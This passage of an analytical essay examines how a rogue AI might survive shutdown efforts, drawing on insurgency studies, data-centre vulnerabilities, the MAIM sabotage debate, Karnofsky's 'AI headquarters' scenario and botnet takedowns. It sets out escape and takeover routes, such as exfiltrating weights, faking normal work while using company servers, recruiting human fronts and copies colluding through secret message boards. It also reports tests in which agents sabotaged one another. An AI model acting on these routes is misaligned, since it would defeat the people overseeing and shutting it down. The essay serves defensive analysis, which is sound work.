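Connable and Libicki then tested about a dozen factors together on the 73 finished wars. State support for the insurgents had a strong effect. Sanctuary had an effect in the same direction but narrowly missed statistical significance, as would be expected if the two tend to occur together. Applied to the 16 unfinished wars, the model predicted 14 government victories, two mixed results and no insurgent victories. One of those wars was in Afghanistan, where the Taliban retreated to Pakistan in 2001, recovered there, outlasted the Americans and took power in 2021. The model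 failed to predict this, though the simpler finding about willing hosts would have favoured the Taliban.

*Keys to Successful Counterinsurgency Campaigns Explored* (2010) summarises a study by a second group at RAND of what governments did right in 30 wars that began and ended between 1978 and 2008. The researchers distinguished popular support from tangible support, meaning the guerrillas' ability to get people, equipment, money, intelligence and sanctuary. The two usually went together, but when they did not, the side that won the contest over tangible support won the war. Paul and Clarke, in *Evidence of Effective Approaches to Counterinsurgency, 1978-2008*, call the ability to cut off this support the best predictor of a government's success.

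In *Qualitative Comparative Analysis of 30 Insurgencies, 1978-2008*, Paul, Clarke and Grill (2012) recorded whether the government in each war used each of 20 approaches, then looked for combinations that separated victories from defeats. The balance of good and bad practices separated all 30 correctly. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the researchers were sorting past wars whose results they already knew. *Paths to Victory* (Paul, Clarke and colleagues, 2013) extended the comparison to 71 wars since 1945. According to ASPI Strategist's *Paths to victory in the Australian defence and security context*, governments have usually reduced insurgents' tangible support by persuading local people to stop helping, controlling borders, and putting diplomatic pressure on outside sponsors.

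*Third-Party Insurgencies* (Lawrence, 2016), however, reports an analysis of 83 conflicts in which outside support made little difference to insurgents' success rate. The analysis was done by the Dupuy Institute, a military history research group. Insurgents with considerable outside support won five conflicts and lost nine, while those who relied mainly on local resources won seven and lost 11. The result held when the institute removed peacekeeping operations and other cases that were not clearly insurgencies.

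Part of the disagreement may come from what each study measured, since guerrillas can have sanctuary across a border without receiving many weapons, or the reverse. States may also give the most help to movements that are already in trouble, or abandon those that are about to lose, and both would distort the results. Connable and Libicki found that insurgents without a sponsor won only three wars and lost 18, a much worse record than Lawrence gives for largely homegrown movements. The results must depend heavily on how analysts classify particular wars. The case for sanctuary is stronger than the case for outside help in general, because the histories of Greece, Algeria and Afghanistan show how sanctuary worked.

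All these samples leave out most failures. To qualify for the list that Connable and Libicki started from, a war had to kill at least 1,000 people in total and an average of 100 a year. Guevara's campaign in Bolivia was far too small to qualify, as were many groups that the police broke up within months, most of which were hidden and had no base. Because the statistics describe movements that had already become hard to destroy, they exaggerate how well scattered groups survive.

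Across these cases, scattering can preserve a defeated movement for years, but the movement rarely wins unless it later gathers its forces or its enemy gives up. Strongholds help a movement tax, train and govern, and they tend to last while a border or a patron protects them. In Idlib, in north-western Syria, for example, Turkish troops and a ceasefire shielded a rebel enclave from 2020 onward. In late 2024 its fighters launched an offensive that overthrew the Syrian government in less than two weeks.

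### How far an AI resembles an insurgency

Some AI researchers cite this history when arguing about whether a rogue AI could survive on its own. Governments have struggled to eliminate insurgent groups and hacker networks despite enormous effort, and these researchers suggest that an AI with roughly human abilities could be just as hard to remove. They do not necessarily think it could obtain a large share of the world's computing power or take over anything. Sceptics reply that an operation becomes easier to detect as it grows, and that a hunted AI would have far less hardware than the leading developers.

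Hacker groups are a closer comparison for a rogue AI than guerrillas are, and they also depend on sanctuary. Gangs that last for years often owe their survival more to where they live than to skill at hiding. In February 2024 police from several countries seized the servers of LockBit, a gang that locked victims' files and demanded payment. The gang had a new website running within days. American prosecutors later identified its leader as a Russian citizen living in Russia, out of their reach. Lapsus$, a group that broke into Microsoft and Nvidia in 2022, had members in Britain, and the police began arresting them within weeks.

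An AI would not need some of the things guerrillas need most. It would not have to persuade villagers to feed it or spend years recruiting and training young men to replace its losses. It would not need a leader like Guzmán, since any copy could have the same abilities as the rest. A government also could not weaken it with land reform, an amnesty or a fairer constitution, the kind of measures Connable and Libicki consider essential to a lasting settlement.

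However, if an AI's copies are identical, what investigators learn about the habits and weaknesses of one may apply to all the others. They can examine a seized running copy for as long as they like, whereas a captured guerrilla knows a few names and may refuse to give them. In the Algiers calculation, identical copies could therefore raise the chance that one discovery leads to the next.

Guerrillas can live in a forest on rice and captured rifles, but an AI would have to buy or steal hardware, power and network access, nearly all of which comes from companies that keep records and can refuse service. The RAND finding about tangible support therefore applies to an AI better than the one about popular support. A government willing to host the AI would make it less dependent on these companies, much as Yugoslavia's support helped the guerrillas in Greece.

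Mao's phases also suggest a limit on what scattered copies could achieve. A guerrilla movement that wants to govern eventually has to gather an army, which government forces can then find. Similarly, an AI that wanted to train a stronger successor, or run many copies of a very large model, would probably need a great deal of hardware in a few places.

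## What has to be destroyed to stop an AI

An attack can switch off every machine an AI is running on but leave its weights untouched on a drive elsewhere. Another attack can leave a few copies running, but too slowly to threaten anyone. Before choosing weapons, a defender therefore has to decide what would count as stopping the AI.

### Four levels of survival

An AI can survive at four levels. At the lowest, only a stored copy remains. At the second, a running copy can still act. At the third, capacity, the AI has enough computing power to act at scale, for instance to run thousands of copies or train a stronger successor. At the fourth, replacement, it can replace lost hardware. This requires chip factories, builders and power equipment, and either money or control over the people who supply them.

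| Level | What removes it | How fast it can return |
|---|---|---|
| Stored copy | Erasing or destroying every drive that holds the file | Hours, if one other copy survives; otherwise someone has to train the model again |
| Running copy | Stopping the program or cutting the machine's power | Minutes to hours, given a stored copy and suitable hardware |
| Capacity | Shutting down, seizing or destroying data centres, or keeping the AI out of them | Perhaps days if other data centres are open to it; up to two years to build a large one |
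| Replacement | Stopping the production or sale of chips and other equipment | Several years for a new chip factory |

An AI can return from a stored copy within hours because its files are not very large. GLM-5.2, a large model that anyone may download, takes up more than a terabyte, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*. An external drive can hold that much, and a one-gigabit connection can transfer a terabyte in a little over two hours. Running the model is harder, because a terabyte of weights would need 13 Nvidia H100s, widely used AI chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each.

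Nobody could realistically erase a model like GLM-5.2, because people all over the world may already hold legitimate copies. If it went rogue, defenders would have to focus on the other three levels. A developer that keeps its weights secret has a better chance of removing every stored copy, if it notices a leak before the weights spread.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) lists five kinds of infrastructure that an AI outside human control would depend on: data centres, networks, robots, production and electricity. The AI would need all five to operate worldwide, though some of them might be enough for it to survive in one region. Shutting down all five would stop the AI from acting but might not destroy it, because a copy stored on a drive needs none of them to survive.

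### Where the computing power is

Computing capacity is much harder to scatter than a file. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), the largest site in November was Anthropic and Amazon's data centre at New Carlisle, whose computing hardware could draw about 1,037 megawatts. Colossus 2 could draw about 946 megawatts and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene about 824. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average.

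Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, estimates the power of data centres from satellite images, permits and company statements. It expects about 80 per cent of its estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure, which for New Carlisle means roughly 740 to 1,450 megawatts. An outside group can find these data centres from largely public evidence, so a government would have little trouble doing the same.

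Household devices are a poor substitute for data centers. Anthropic estimates that two million hijacked devices would supply about as much computing power as 40 H100s, according to Tom's Hardware. The largest data center in September 2024, Colossus 1, had the equivalent of 100,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI. Matching it at that rate would take five billion devices. The estimate is based on cheap Android TV boxes, and considerably fewer devices would be needed if they were more powerful.

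However, AI computing power is less concentrated than it can seem. *Largest AI Data Center*, an Epoch AI analysis, estimates that the sites in Epoch AI's database held the equivalent of 5.2 million H100s at the end of March 2026, out of about 20.2 million worldwide. Almost three-quarters was therefore elsewhere, much of it presumably in smaller data centres. An attack that destroyed every site in the database would stop the largest training runs but leave plenty of hardware that an AI could run on if it could get access.

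The large sites would take time to rebuild. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts the time from empty land to operation at under two years, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts the cost in the tens of billions of dollars. Others would keep building during that time, and the computing power of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that continued, an AI that lost the largest site and took two years to rebuild it would have only about a tenth of the computing power of the new largest site.

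### The chance of finding every copy

Suppose an AI has 1,000 copies, and hunters find and destroy each one with probability 0.99, independently of the others. The chance that they destroy all of them is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004, and on average ten copies survive. If the hunters raise their success rate to 0.9999, the chance of destroying all of them is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.90.

If there are *n* copies and hunters miss each one with a small probability *q*, the chance of finding them all is roughly e^(−*nq*). The product *nq* is the average number of survivors, and hunters have to keep it at about 0.1 to have a 90 per cent chance of finding every copy. If there are ten times as many copies, *q* therefore has to be ten times smaller. For a million copies, it has to be about one in ten million.

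Those figures assume that no survivor makes new copies during the hunt.

Destroying 990 of an AI's 1,000 copies removes 99 per cent of its computing power, if the copies supplied that power, and may make it harmless for some time. But the AI may be able to start again from any one of the ten survivors, so the attack has failed if the defender's aim was to eliminate every copy of the weights.

### Weaknesses the copies share

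Now suppose that all 1,000 copies share one weakness, and defenders have an even chance of using it to remove every copy at once. If that fails, they hunt the copies one by one, with a 0.99 chance of removing each. The AI's chance of surviving is 0.5 × (1 − 0.00004), or just under one half, and adding more copies would barely raise it. If defenders found a second, unrelated shared weakness with the same odds, the AI's chance would fall to about one in four.

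Defenders who relied only on hunting down 1,000 copies would have to raise their success rate for each copy from 0.99 to about 0.9993 to reduce the AI's chance of survival to one half. Looking for something the copies have in common may well be easier.

Copies of an AI could all fail together if they depend on the same thing. They might all run on the same software, so one flaw or faulty update could stop them, much as the CrowdStrike update crashed millions of Windows computers. They might rent machines from the same supplier, which could close their accounts, or pay through the same channel, which a bank or court could block.

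Copies of one model may also make the same mistakes. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which 30 agents built on the same model started work on a computer game at the same time. Eighteen gave their branch of the code the same name. In another experiment, agents competing for a system with limited capacity flooded it with requests, and in one run only 117 of 2.4 million got through. Anthropic expects agents outside the laboratory to vary more, because they will have different backgrounds.

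Using different models might not remove the problem. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that found similar errors and similar susceptibility to attack in models from different companies.

Most of these weaknesses affect only running copies, so closing an account or breaking a program does nothing to a file on a disconnected drive. Defenders may also have the same weaknesses as the AI, since a supplier that shuts down to stop it cuts off its other customers. Gruetzemacher would reserve widespread shutdowns of power and production for an imminent threat to human control, because losing medical care, food and water could affect billions of people.

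### Whether the copies would stay allied

Copies of an AI are more dangerous if they work together. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, gave an early argument that copies would cooperate. He was writing about software imitations of human brains, which would be easy to copy. He thought evolutionary pressures would favour "superorganisms", groups of related copies whose members would sacrifice themselves for the group. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, the economist Robin Hanson summarised part of the reasoning, which is that coordination can bring huge gains and shared values make it easier.

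The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face partly fits this picture. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) recounts how one agent set up a secret message board and, as its computing budget ran down, handed its work to a successor with more resources, which assigned jobs to the others. Axios reports that the group sacrificed some of its own agents. But only about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents in the test found each other on the board, and they all had to pass the same test.

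Copies of an AI with identical weights can have different aims, because a model's instructions also shape what it tries to do. Anthropic told three instances of the same model to rewrite one program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about each other. The instances of every model tested soon began to sabotage each other by disabling accounts and killing each other's programs. In 98 per cent of the runs with Mythos 5, a recent model, they eventually agreed to a truce. In most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the conflict ended by force or was never settled.

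Kundu and colleagues tested nine models on the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. With no information about the other player, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time.

The researchers then told each model how similar the other player was to it, on a scale from 0 to 100 per cent. Six of the nine models always defected at zero and always cooperated once the score reached a threshold between 60 and 80 per cent. A player that expects a near-copy to make the same choice is in effect choosing between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. But GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score, and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80 per cent and then stopped as the score rose further.

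Larger groups found cooperation much harder. Kundu and colleagues also worked out how much players who reason about similarity could lose by failing to cooperate. As a share of the gap between the best and worst payoffs, the loss for each is at most

1 − *b*ⁿ⁻¹,

where *n* is the number of players and *b* is the probability that another player will change strategy in the same way. If *b* is 0.99, two players lose at most 1 per cent. With 1,000 players the limit is more than 99.99 per cent, so the formula guarantees almost nothing. This is a worst case, and the researchers show that it does not arise in games that meet a fairly natural condition.

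Even copies of one model might not be similar enough. Kundu and colleagues point out that exact copies would need the same model, numerical precision, surrounding software and instructions, and they consider this combination rare in practice. An AI spread over many kinds of hardware would probably not have it. Alliances between different models look even less certain. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) compared 25 models in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, using the same game and prompt, and found cooperation rates from 1.5 to 71.5 per cent.

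Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, gives another reason for doubt. It expects many misaligned AIs either to care about themselves in particular or to be unsure what they would value after reflection. This would make it harder to predict whether other AIs would end up with the same goals. A commenter replied that an AI could be unsure of its own values without doubting that others share them. That reply seems strongest for exact copies, which would probably reach the same conclusions.

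If copies do cooperate, cutting their communications may not be enough to stop them. *The Pando Problem* argues that people who think of AIs as human-like individuals may overestimate how stable their goals are and underestimate how well similar systems can coordinate without exchanging messages. In one of Anthropic's experiments, researchers removed every direct channel between agents selling the same product, and the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny using only a public list of offers.

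Nearly all this evidence comes from short games or from tasks that people set, so it is a weak guide to what copies would do after being pursued for months. Copies with the same weights and the same task would probably cooperate at first, but might come to disagree as their circumstances changed. Disagreement would mainly limit what they could do, because large operations take coordination. It would not delete any stored copies, and defenders would still have to find copies that were working against each other.

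### Lasting safety or more time

A defender who wants lasting safety has to deal with the AI's stored copies. Gruetzemacher divides the response to a rogue AI into containment, which cuts off the infrastructure it needs, and neutralisation, which eliminates the threat. Containment can succeed even if the AI survives. But if defenders then restore the networks and data centres, any remaining copies could start running again, and the danger could return to nearly its former level.

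Gruetzemacher thinks the only sure alternative is to leave some or all of the restrictions in place indefinitely. Replacing the network and computing equipment could also make defenders nearly certain that the AI was gone. Gruetzemacher doubts that anyone would go this far unless the damage had come close to threatening humanity's existence.

A defender who only wants to gain time can attack the AI's computing capacity and leave the file alone. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) describes shutting down an AI confined to data centres as relatively straightforward technically, but says it is unclear whether anyone could shut down one that had spread across personal computers. If the remaining copies were as weak as those on the TV boxes, defenders might still gain a good deal of time.

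How long people could delay a rogue AI would depend on how soon it could get into other data centres. Most AI computing power lies outside the largest sites, so controlling access to the remaining machines may delay the AI longer than destroying buildings would. Stopping the running copies without doing either might delay it by only hours.

Cutting off the AI's supply of replacement machines works much more slowly. If a tenth of its machines failed each year and it could not get new ones, half would still be working after about six and a half years. Waiting also hurts the defender if chip makers keep improving their products for everyone else, because a stored copy that needs 13 chips today may need only a few by the time someone starts it.

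## One fortified data centre as a refuge

Hijacked household devices supply so little computing power that a rogue AI with large ambitions would have good reason to stay in a big data centre. It would most likely use a fortified data centre that people had already built for another purpose. For example, if two governments raced to develop advanced AI, each might keep its best system in a guarded military site to protect it from the other's spies and missiles, and the system could go rogue there.

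### What a single site offers

The main advantage of a single data centre is speed. To train a large model, thousands of chips each process part of the data and calculate how the weights should change, then combine their results before the next step. Clubic's *Guerre en Iran*, an article on wartime threats to data centres, explains that the cables between the chips are in effect part of the computer. Spreading the chips over several sites slows training and reduces the amount of useful computing power that the same money buys.

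Suppose each step requires the chips to exchange a terabyte of data. A 400-gigabit link, common inside data centres, can carry that in 20 seconds, while a one-gigabit connection takes more than two hours. Real systems use many links at once, and engineers have found ways to exchange less data, but chips in one building still have a large advantage.

A single site also gives its owner one place to defend. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) had planned a 5-gigawatt AI campus on 26 square kilometres near Abu Dhabi, and began reviewing the plan after Iran attacked the Gulf states in March 2026. In *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, six anonymous sources described plans for drone and missile interceptors, jamming equipment, blast-resistant concrete, and extra power and cooling systems. Officials were also considering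 putting some buildings underground and the most sensitive data inside mountains. G42, the company leading the project, said work was progressing as planned.

Four of the sources also expected the UAE to split the campus into a network of data centres across the country. If they are right, a rich state with strong reasons to protect its computers does not trust hardening alone. Secrecy had already failed in April, when Iran's armed forces released a video with a map of the first site. The location was not public, and two sources confirmed that the map was right. A building at a known position is an easy target for accurate missiles, as the history of silos showed.

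A military fortress would have another weakness as a refuge for an AI. Its guards and interceptors would keep out a rival's forces, but the soldiers and engineers who run the site would already be inside, and they could turn off the power. The AI would be safe there only while its hosts were unable or unwilling to do that.

### Cutting off supplies

Attackers who cannot get in can still cut off the site's outside supplies, of which electricity is the most urgent. Without the grid, the site has to run on backup generators. At about 0.27 litres of diesel per kilowatt-hour, a 100 MW site burns roughly 650,000 litres a day, or about 22 tanker loads, and the largest sites draw ten times as much power. Data centres usually store enough fuel for a few days at most. A site with its own gas power station would last longer, but only while its pipeline worked. A nuclear reactor can run for more than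 a year on one load of fuel, but it needs skilled operators and is itself a fixed target.

Cooling is nearly as urgent, because almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. Removing 100 MW of heat by evaporating water takes about 3.6 million litres a day. Some sites recirculate their water and use much less, but they still need large outdoor fans and radiators to release the heat. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, said that knocking out some of the chillers can take a data centre fully offline (Kahn, 2026, *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*).

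An underground data centre would still have to release its heat outside, through openings that can be attacked. In June 2025 American bombers targeted the ventilation shafts of Fordow, an Iranian uranium-enrichment plant deep inside a mountain. Intelligence agencies and officials disagreed about how much damage the bombs did. But a 100 MW data centre would have to release far more heat than an enrichment plant, so it would need more or larger openings.

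Cutting the data centre's fibre-optic cables would leave the AI running but make it much harder for it to earn money, direct machines elsewhere or contact human helpers. Its opponents would also have to block radio and satellite links, because even a slow link can carry short instructions. An isolated AI could go on training a successor until the power failed.

A shortage of spare parts would take longer to matter. In 2024 Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training a model on 16,384 chips, or about one every three hours. Most came from hardware faults, but software handled nearly all the interruptions with little human help. A besieged site could therefore lose chips for months and merely slow down. Losing a pump, a generator or a large transformer would be more serious. At most sites today only people could repair or replace one, so if the staff left, the AI would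 depend on none of them breaking.

A siege also leaves stored copies on the drives, so defenders would eventually have to enter the building and erase them. They would know where to find every copy unless the AI had already sent one elsewhere. Cutting the network before the power would reduce that risk, because an AI that noticed its fuel running low would have a motive to send its weights out and several days in which to do it.

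### The strikes in the Gulf and Ukraine's evacuated data

Iranian drones damaged ordinary data centres in March 2026, when Iran was retaliating against neighbours that hosted American forces during its war with the United States and Israel. 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai* describes outages that Amazon's customers began to report on 1 March. About 60 services failed, and Amazon said only that "objects" had hit its data centres in the UAE and caused sparks and fire.

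Two days later, Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported that Amazon had confirmed the cause. Drones had directly struck two of its sites in the UAE, and a strike near a site in Bahrain had damaged it. According to Chan's *Iran's revenge* (2026), the strikes damaged buildings and disrupted power, and water used against the fires did further harm. The sites had guards, fences and cameras, but these were meant to stop intruders.

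Amazon divides each of its regions into at least three zones, which are separate enough that a fire or power cut should affect only one. But all the zones in a region lie within 100 kilometres of each other, and Iran could reach them all. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that Iran's strikes disabled two of the three zones in the UAE at once, so the usual backup arrangements failed. The disruption affected banking, payments, delivery apps and business software in the region, but Chan reports that it was local and limited compared with the worldwide outages that faulty software had caused.

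Repairs took far longer than after a software fault. On 24 March, Capacity's *AWS Bahrain outage linked to drone activity* (2026) reported a second disruption in Bahrain, though Amazon did not say whether drones had hit its buildings. At the end of April, Amazon expected repairs in the UAE to take several more months. It had suspended billing there, and Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026) reported that 37 services were still disrupted. Amazon still gave no date for recovery in September, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. That month, Markovic's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026) reported that some customers had permanently lost data in both countries.

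From the first days, Amazon told customers to move their work to other regions. Customers whose only copy was in a ruined building could not start again elsewhere, as they could have with a backup outside the Gulf. An AI would likewise need a copy of its weights somewhere else to recover from the destruction of its data centre.

These strikes are weak evidence about fortified sites, because Amazon's data centres were not built to resist an air attack. They do show that an attacker can put a data centre out of use for at least six months without flattening it.

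Kahn reports that these are believed to be the first deliberate air strikes on data centres. But Microsoft said in 2022 that Russia had targeted a Ukrainian government data centre with a missile early in its invasion. Ukrainian law had barred ministries from storing their data in the public cloud, so they used servers in government buildings. Parliament changed the law in February 2022, a week before the invasion. Officials then copied records to data centres elsewhere in Europe, partly over the internet and partly on suitcase-sized storage devices that Amazon sent through Poland. By the end of the year, Amazon said it had helped move more than 10 petabytes (10 million gigabytes) of data.

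The weights of a large model such as GLM-5.2 take up about one ten-thousandth as much space as the data Ukraine transferred. Defenders should therefore assume that a copy could leave a threatened site quickly if its connections still worked. Ukraine also had friendly governments and companies ready to receive its data, with computers that could use it. A rogue AI would need both to resume work at close to its former scale.

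### The argument that data centres are easy to sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that any large AI project is vulnerable to a determined state. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded Scale AI. They were writing about rivalry between states, above all the United States and China. A country that built superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, might dominate the others or lose control of the system. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore expect rivals to sabotage any project that comes close. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

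Hendrycks and colleagues describe increasingly severe measures that a state could take against the project. It would start by spying. It could then covertly sabotage the project by getting insiders to tamper with the weights or hackers to spoil the training. If that failed, it could openly launch cyberattacks on the cooling systems or nearby power plants. Missile strikes on data centres would come next, though they think strikes would probably be unnecessary. As a last resort, the state could threaten things unrelated to AI.

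They think hardening would not prevent this. Current defences cannot protect an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles, which are very fast and can manoeuvre. Building one underground could take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Spies and hackers could still get in, and a rival could sabotage the site during construction. Expanding it later would also be extremely hard. If the largest data centre's computing power kept doubling every seven months, an underground site designed to match it would be about 35 times too small after a three-year delay.

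Critics have disputed several steps of this argument. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, doubts that states could tell how close a rival was to superintelligence. They can use satellites and spies to count chips and data centres, but progress may come from better algorithms. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that cost considerably less to develop than its American competitors, and senior American officials said it had surprised them. Arnold also expects development to be spread across many laboratories and sometimes to advance too quickly for spies to follow. A government might miss a breakthrough, or attack a rival that was buying chips for an ordinary cloud service.

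The physical side of the argument has critics too. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that a sufficiently motivated military could build underground, rebuild what it lost, or move training to another site. Developers are also learning to spread training over several locations, which would leave no single building worth attacking. MIRI, a research institute that has long warned about advanced AI, argues in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that sabotage would probably delay a project without stopping it. Developers who notice damage to a model can restore an earlier saved version. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. In two tabletop exercises MIRI describes, American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both countries without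 halting either.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that leading data centres are hard to put underground because they are so large and give off so much heat, and that defending them would take time and money that a competitor could put into research. Hendrycks and Khoja also say that sabotage can be useful even if it only slows a project down or shows how seriously a rival takes the project.

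Hendrycks and Khoja seem right about the next few years, since nobody can quickly put a gigawatt of computers underground. Their critics have the better case in the longer term, especially if training across several sites becomes efficient. The Gulf strikes support both views, because they put large facilities out of action for months, but customers with copies elsewhere could carry on.

Much of this dispute changes when the target is a rogue AI. Sabotage against a rival country only buys time, because the people there want to repair the damage. If an AI had turned on its own operators, they would normally help to shut it down, so an attack might do lasting good. The operators could also tell other governments what was happening inside, which would ease Arnold's problem. Both advantages depend on the operators wanting the AI gone.

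Whether states harden their AI projects also affects what refuge a rogue AI could inherit. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree not to fortify their largest AI projects, so that the threat of sabotage stays credible. Wildeford and Delaney mention a risky alternative, in which the United States would harden its projects, hide their progress and threaten massive retaliation. That might protect the projects from China, but it would also give a rogue AI a much better refuge if American officials lost control of it.

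### Protection by politics

The strongest protection for a data centre may be the threat of retaliation. Bombing a site in a country with nuclear weapons is risky for outsiders, even if the building is not fortified. Wildeford and Delaney note that the American nuclear policy review of 2018 allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A missile strike would probably be even riskier. Chinese leaders might therefore tolerate a dangerous American AI rather than risk a nuclear war over it, and American leaders might do the same with a Chinese one.

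A host state's nuclear weapons would protect the AI from foreign powers but not from the host itself. The host could withdraw its protection, just as a country sheltering a neighbour's guerrillas can, and it could turn off the AI more easily than any foreign power could attack it.

Sharing machines with hospitals or banks would protect an AI differently, because shutting down the site would cut them off too. Under the laws of war, armed forces may attack a civilian building that makes an effective contribution to military action, but not if they expect civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. A government deciding whether to turn off a site on its own territory would similarly have to weigh the harm to patients and the disruption to payments.

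The Gulf strikes suggest that this protection is unreliable. The American military uses some of the same commercial cloud services as banks and taxi apps. Iran's Fars News Agency said Iran had deliberately targeted the Bahrain site for supporting the enemy's military and intelligence work. Amazon declined to comment. If Fars was right, military customers brought an attack on everyone else who used the building.

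A careful defender could move the hospitals' and banks' services to other sites before shutting down the data centre, but that takes time, and a public warning to customers might alert the AI. If the operator can identify the machines the AI is using, the operator can turn off only those, which avoids most of the disruption to other customers.

An owner who denies that anything is wrong could be harder to deal with. The owner might be lying to protect an investment, such as the UAE campus, whose first phase is expected to cost $30 billion, or the AI might have fooled them. A government in an arms race could have another reason for denial. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that officials might accept a double-digit percentage chance of losing control of an AI if the alternative seemed to be falling behind a rival. Such officials would be slow to believe that they had already lost control, and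 even more reluctant to admit it to the rival.

Outsiders would then be able to see the building but not what its computers were doing, and would have to decide whether to attack on that basis. Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that trusted AI systems could one day check a site without revealing its secrets. Arnold objects that the tools for this do not exist yet. MIRI also finds the plan circular, because a state may have to threaten an attack to get the inspection that would show whether an attack was justified.

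### Karnofsky's "AI headquarters"

In his 2022 Cold Takes essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, considered how AIs might secure a physical base. He assumed that a huge number of AIs with roughly human abilities were working together against humanity. If people noticed, they could attack or shut down the few places that held most of the servers. The AIs would therefore need at least one "AI headquarters", a property where they could run servers and build equipment safely.

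Karnofsky suggested several ways AIs could get a headquarters. Human allies, recruited with money, promises or threats, could rent the servers and own the land, so that the authorities would see only an ordinary business. AIs inside a company could pretend to do their assigned work while using its servers for their own plans. If they already operated military equipment, they might defend a piece of territory themselves or make a deal with a government. Once the headquarters had enough weapons and allies, people would hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries. Karnofsky called the details speculative and meant them as examples.

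A rogue AI could plausibly use human owners as cover for a small site. A large site would need planning permission, a grid connection and thousands of chips from a few suppliers, and outside researchers already find such sites from satellite images and permits. Legal ownership would hide the computers' activity better than it would hide the building. It could also delay the police, who would need evidence before they could enter.

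METR found that AI agents could plausibly start small unauthorised operations inside their developers, though not hide them indefinitely. This gives some support to the idea of faking normal work. Taking over most of a data centre would be much harder to hide, because paying customers would notice that their work was not getting done. More capable models might still hide it, especially if the company relied on other copies of the same model to watch for trouble.

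Karnofsky also thought that a huge population of AIs could fit into a fairly small space, possibly underground. He estimated that the computing power needed to train the first human-level AI could run several hundred million copies for a year, assuming each copy needed 10¹⁴ calculations per second. An Nvidia H100 can do about 10¹⁵ under ideal conditions, enough for ten copies, so 300 million copies would need about 30 million H100s. That is one and a half times Epoch AI's estimate of the world's total AI computing power in March 2026. No single fortress could hold such a population today, though Karnofsky was imagining the year 2036, when there may be much more computing power.

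A smaller fortress could still hold many copies. If each H100, with its cooling and other equipment, draws 1.4 kilowatts, a 100 MW site can power about 70,000 of them, enough for 700,000 copies on Karnofsky's estimate of the computing power each copy needs. If the grid were cut, the site would then need about a litre of diesel per copy per day. Nobody knows how much computing power a human-level AI would need, and Karnofsky's figure was a tenth of the central estimate in the study he used. With that central estimate, the same site would hold 70,000 copies.

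Karnofsky's comparison with small countries is the weakest part of his argument. Small countries can usually feed their people, and most have allies and diplomatic recognition that make attacking them risky. An AI headquarters would start with none of these. It would have to build up weapons and supporters while it still depended on outside electricity and parts, and while attackers would still risk little. It would be much safer if the threat stayed ambiguous during that time, or if a government chose to shield it. Karnofsky expected the ambiguity to last, which is believable because owners and governments are reluctant to admit a loss of control.

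He also allowed that people might recognise the threat. In that case, he wrote, the AIs could divide themselves among many headquarters, including some where they secretly used other people's hardware.

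## How botnets survive on other people's computers

Criminals have been secretly using other people's computers for more than twenty years. A botnet is a network of hijacked computers, usually controlled without their owners' knowledge. Its operator can use it to send spam, steal bank passwords, or knock a website offline by making every machine contact the site at once (a denial-of-service attack). Police and security companies have spent those years trying to remove botnets, and their results are the best record of how long hostile software can last on ordinary machines.

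### What a takedown seizes

In a centrally controlled botnet, every infected machine contacts a server run by the operator for instructions. Investigators can seize that server or take over the internet address where the machines look for it. They often put their own server, known as a sinkhole, at that address. The infected machines then connect to the sinkhole and receive no orders, and defenders can identify the machines and warn their owners.

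A peer-to-peer botnet has no central command server. The US Department of Justice's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* defines it as a decentralised network in which infected machines share commands directly with each other. Defenders have to break the links between the machines, which takes much longer to prepare than taking down a server.

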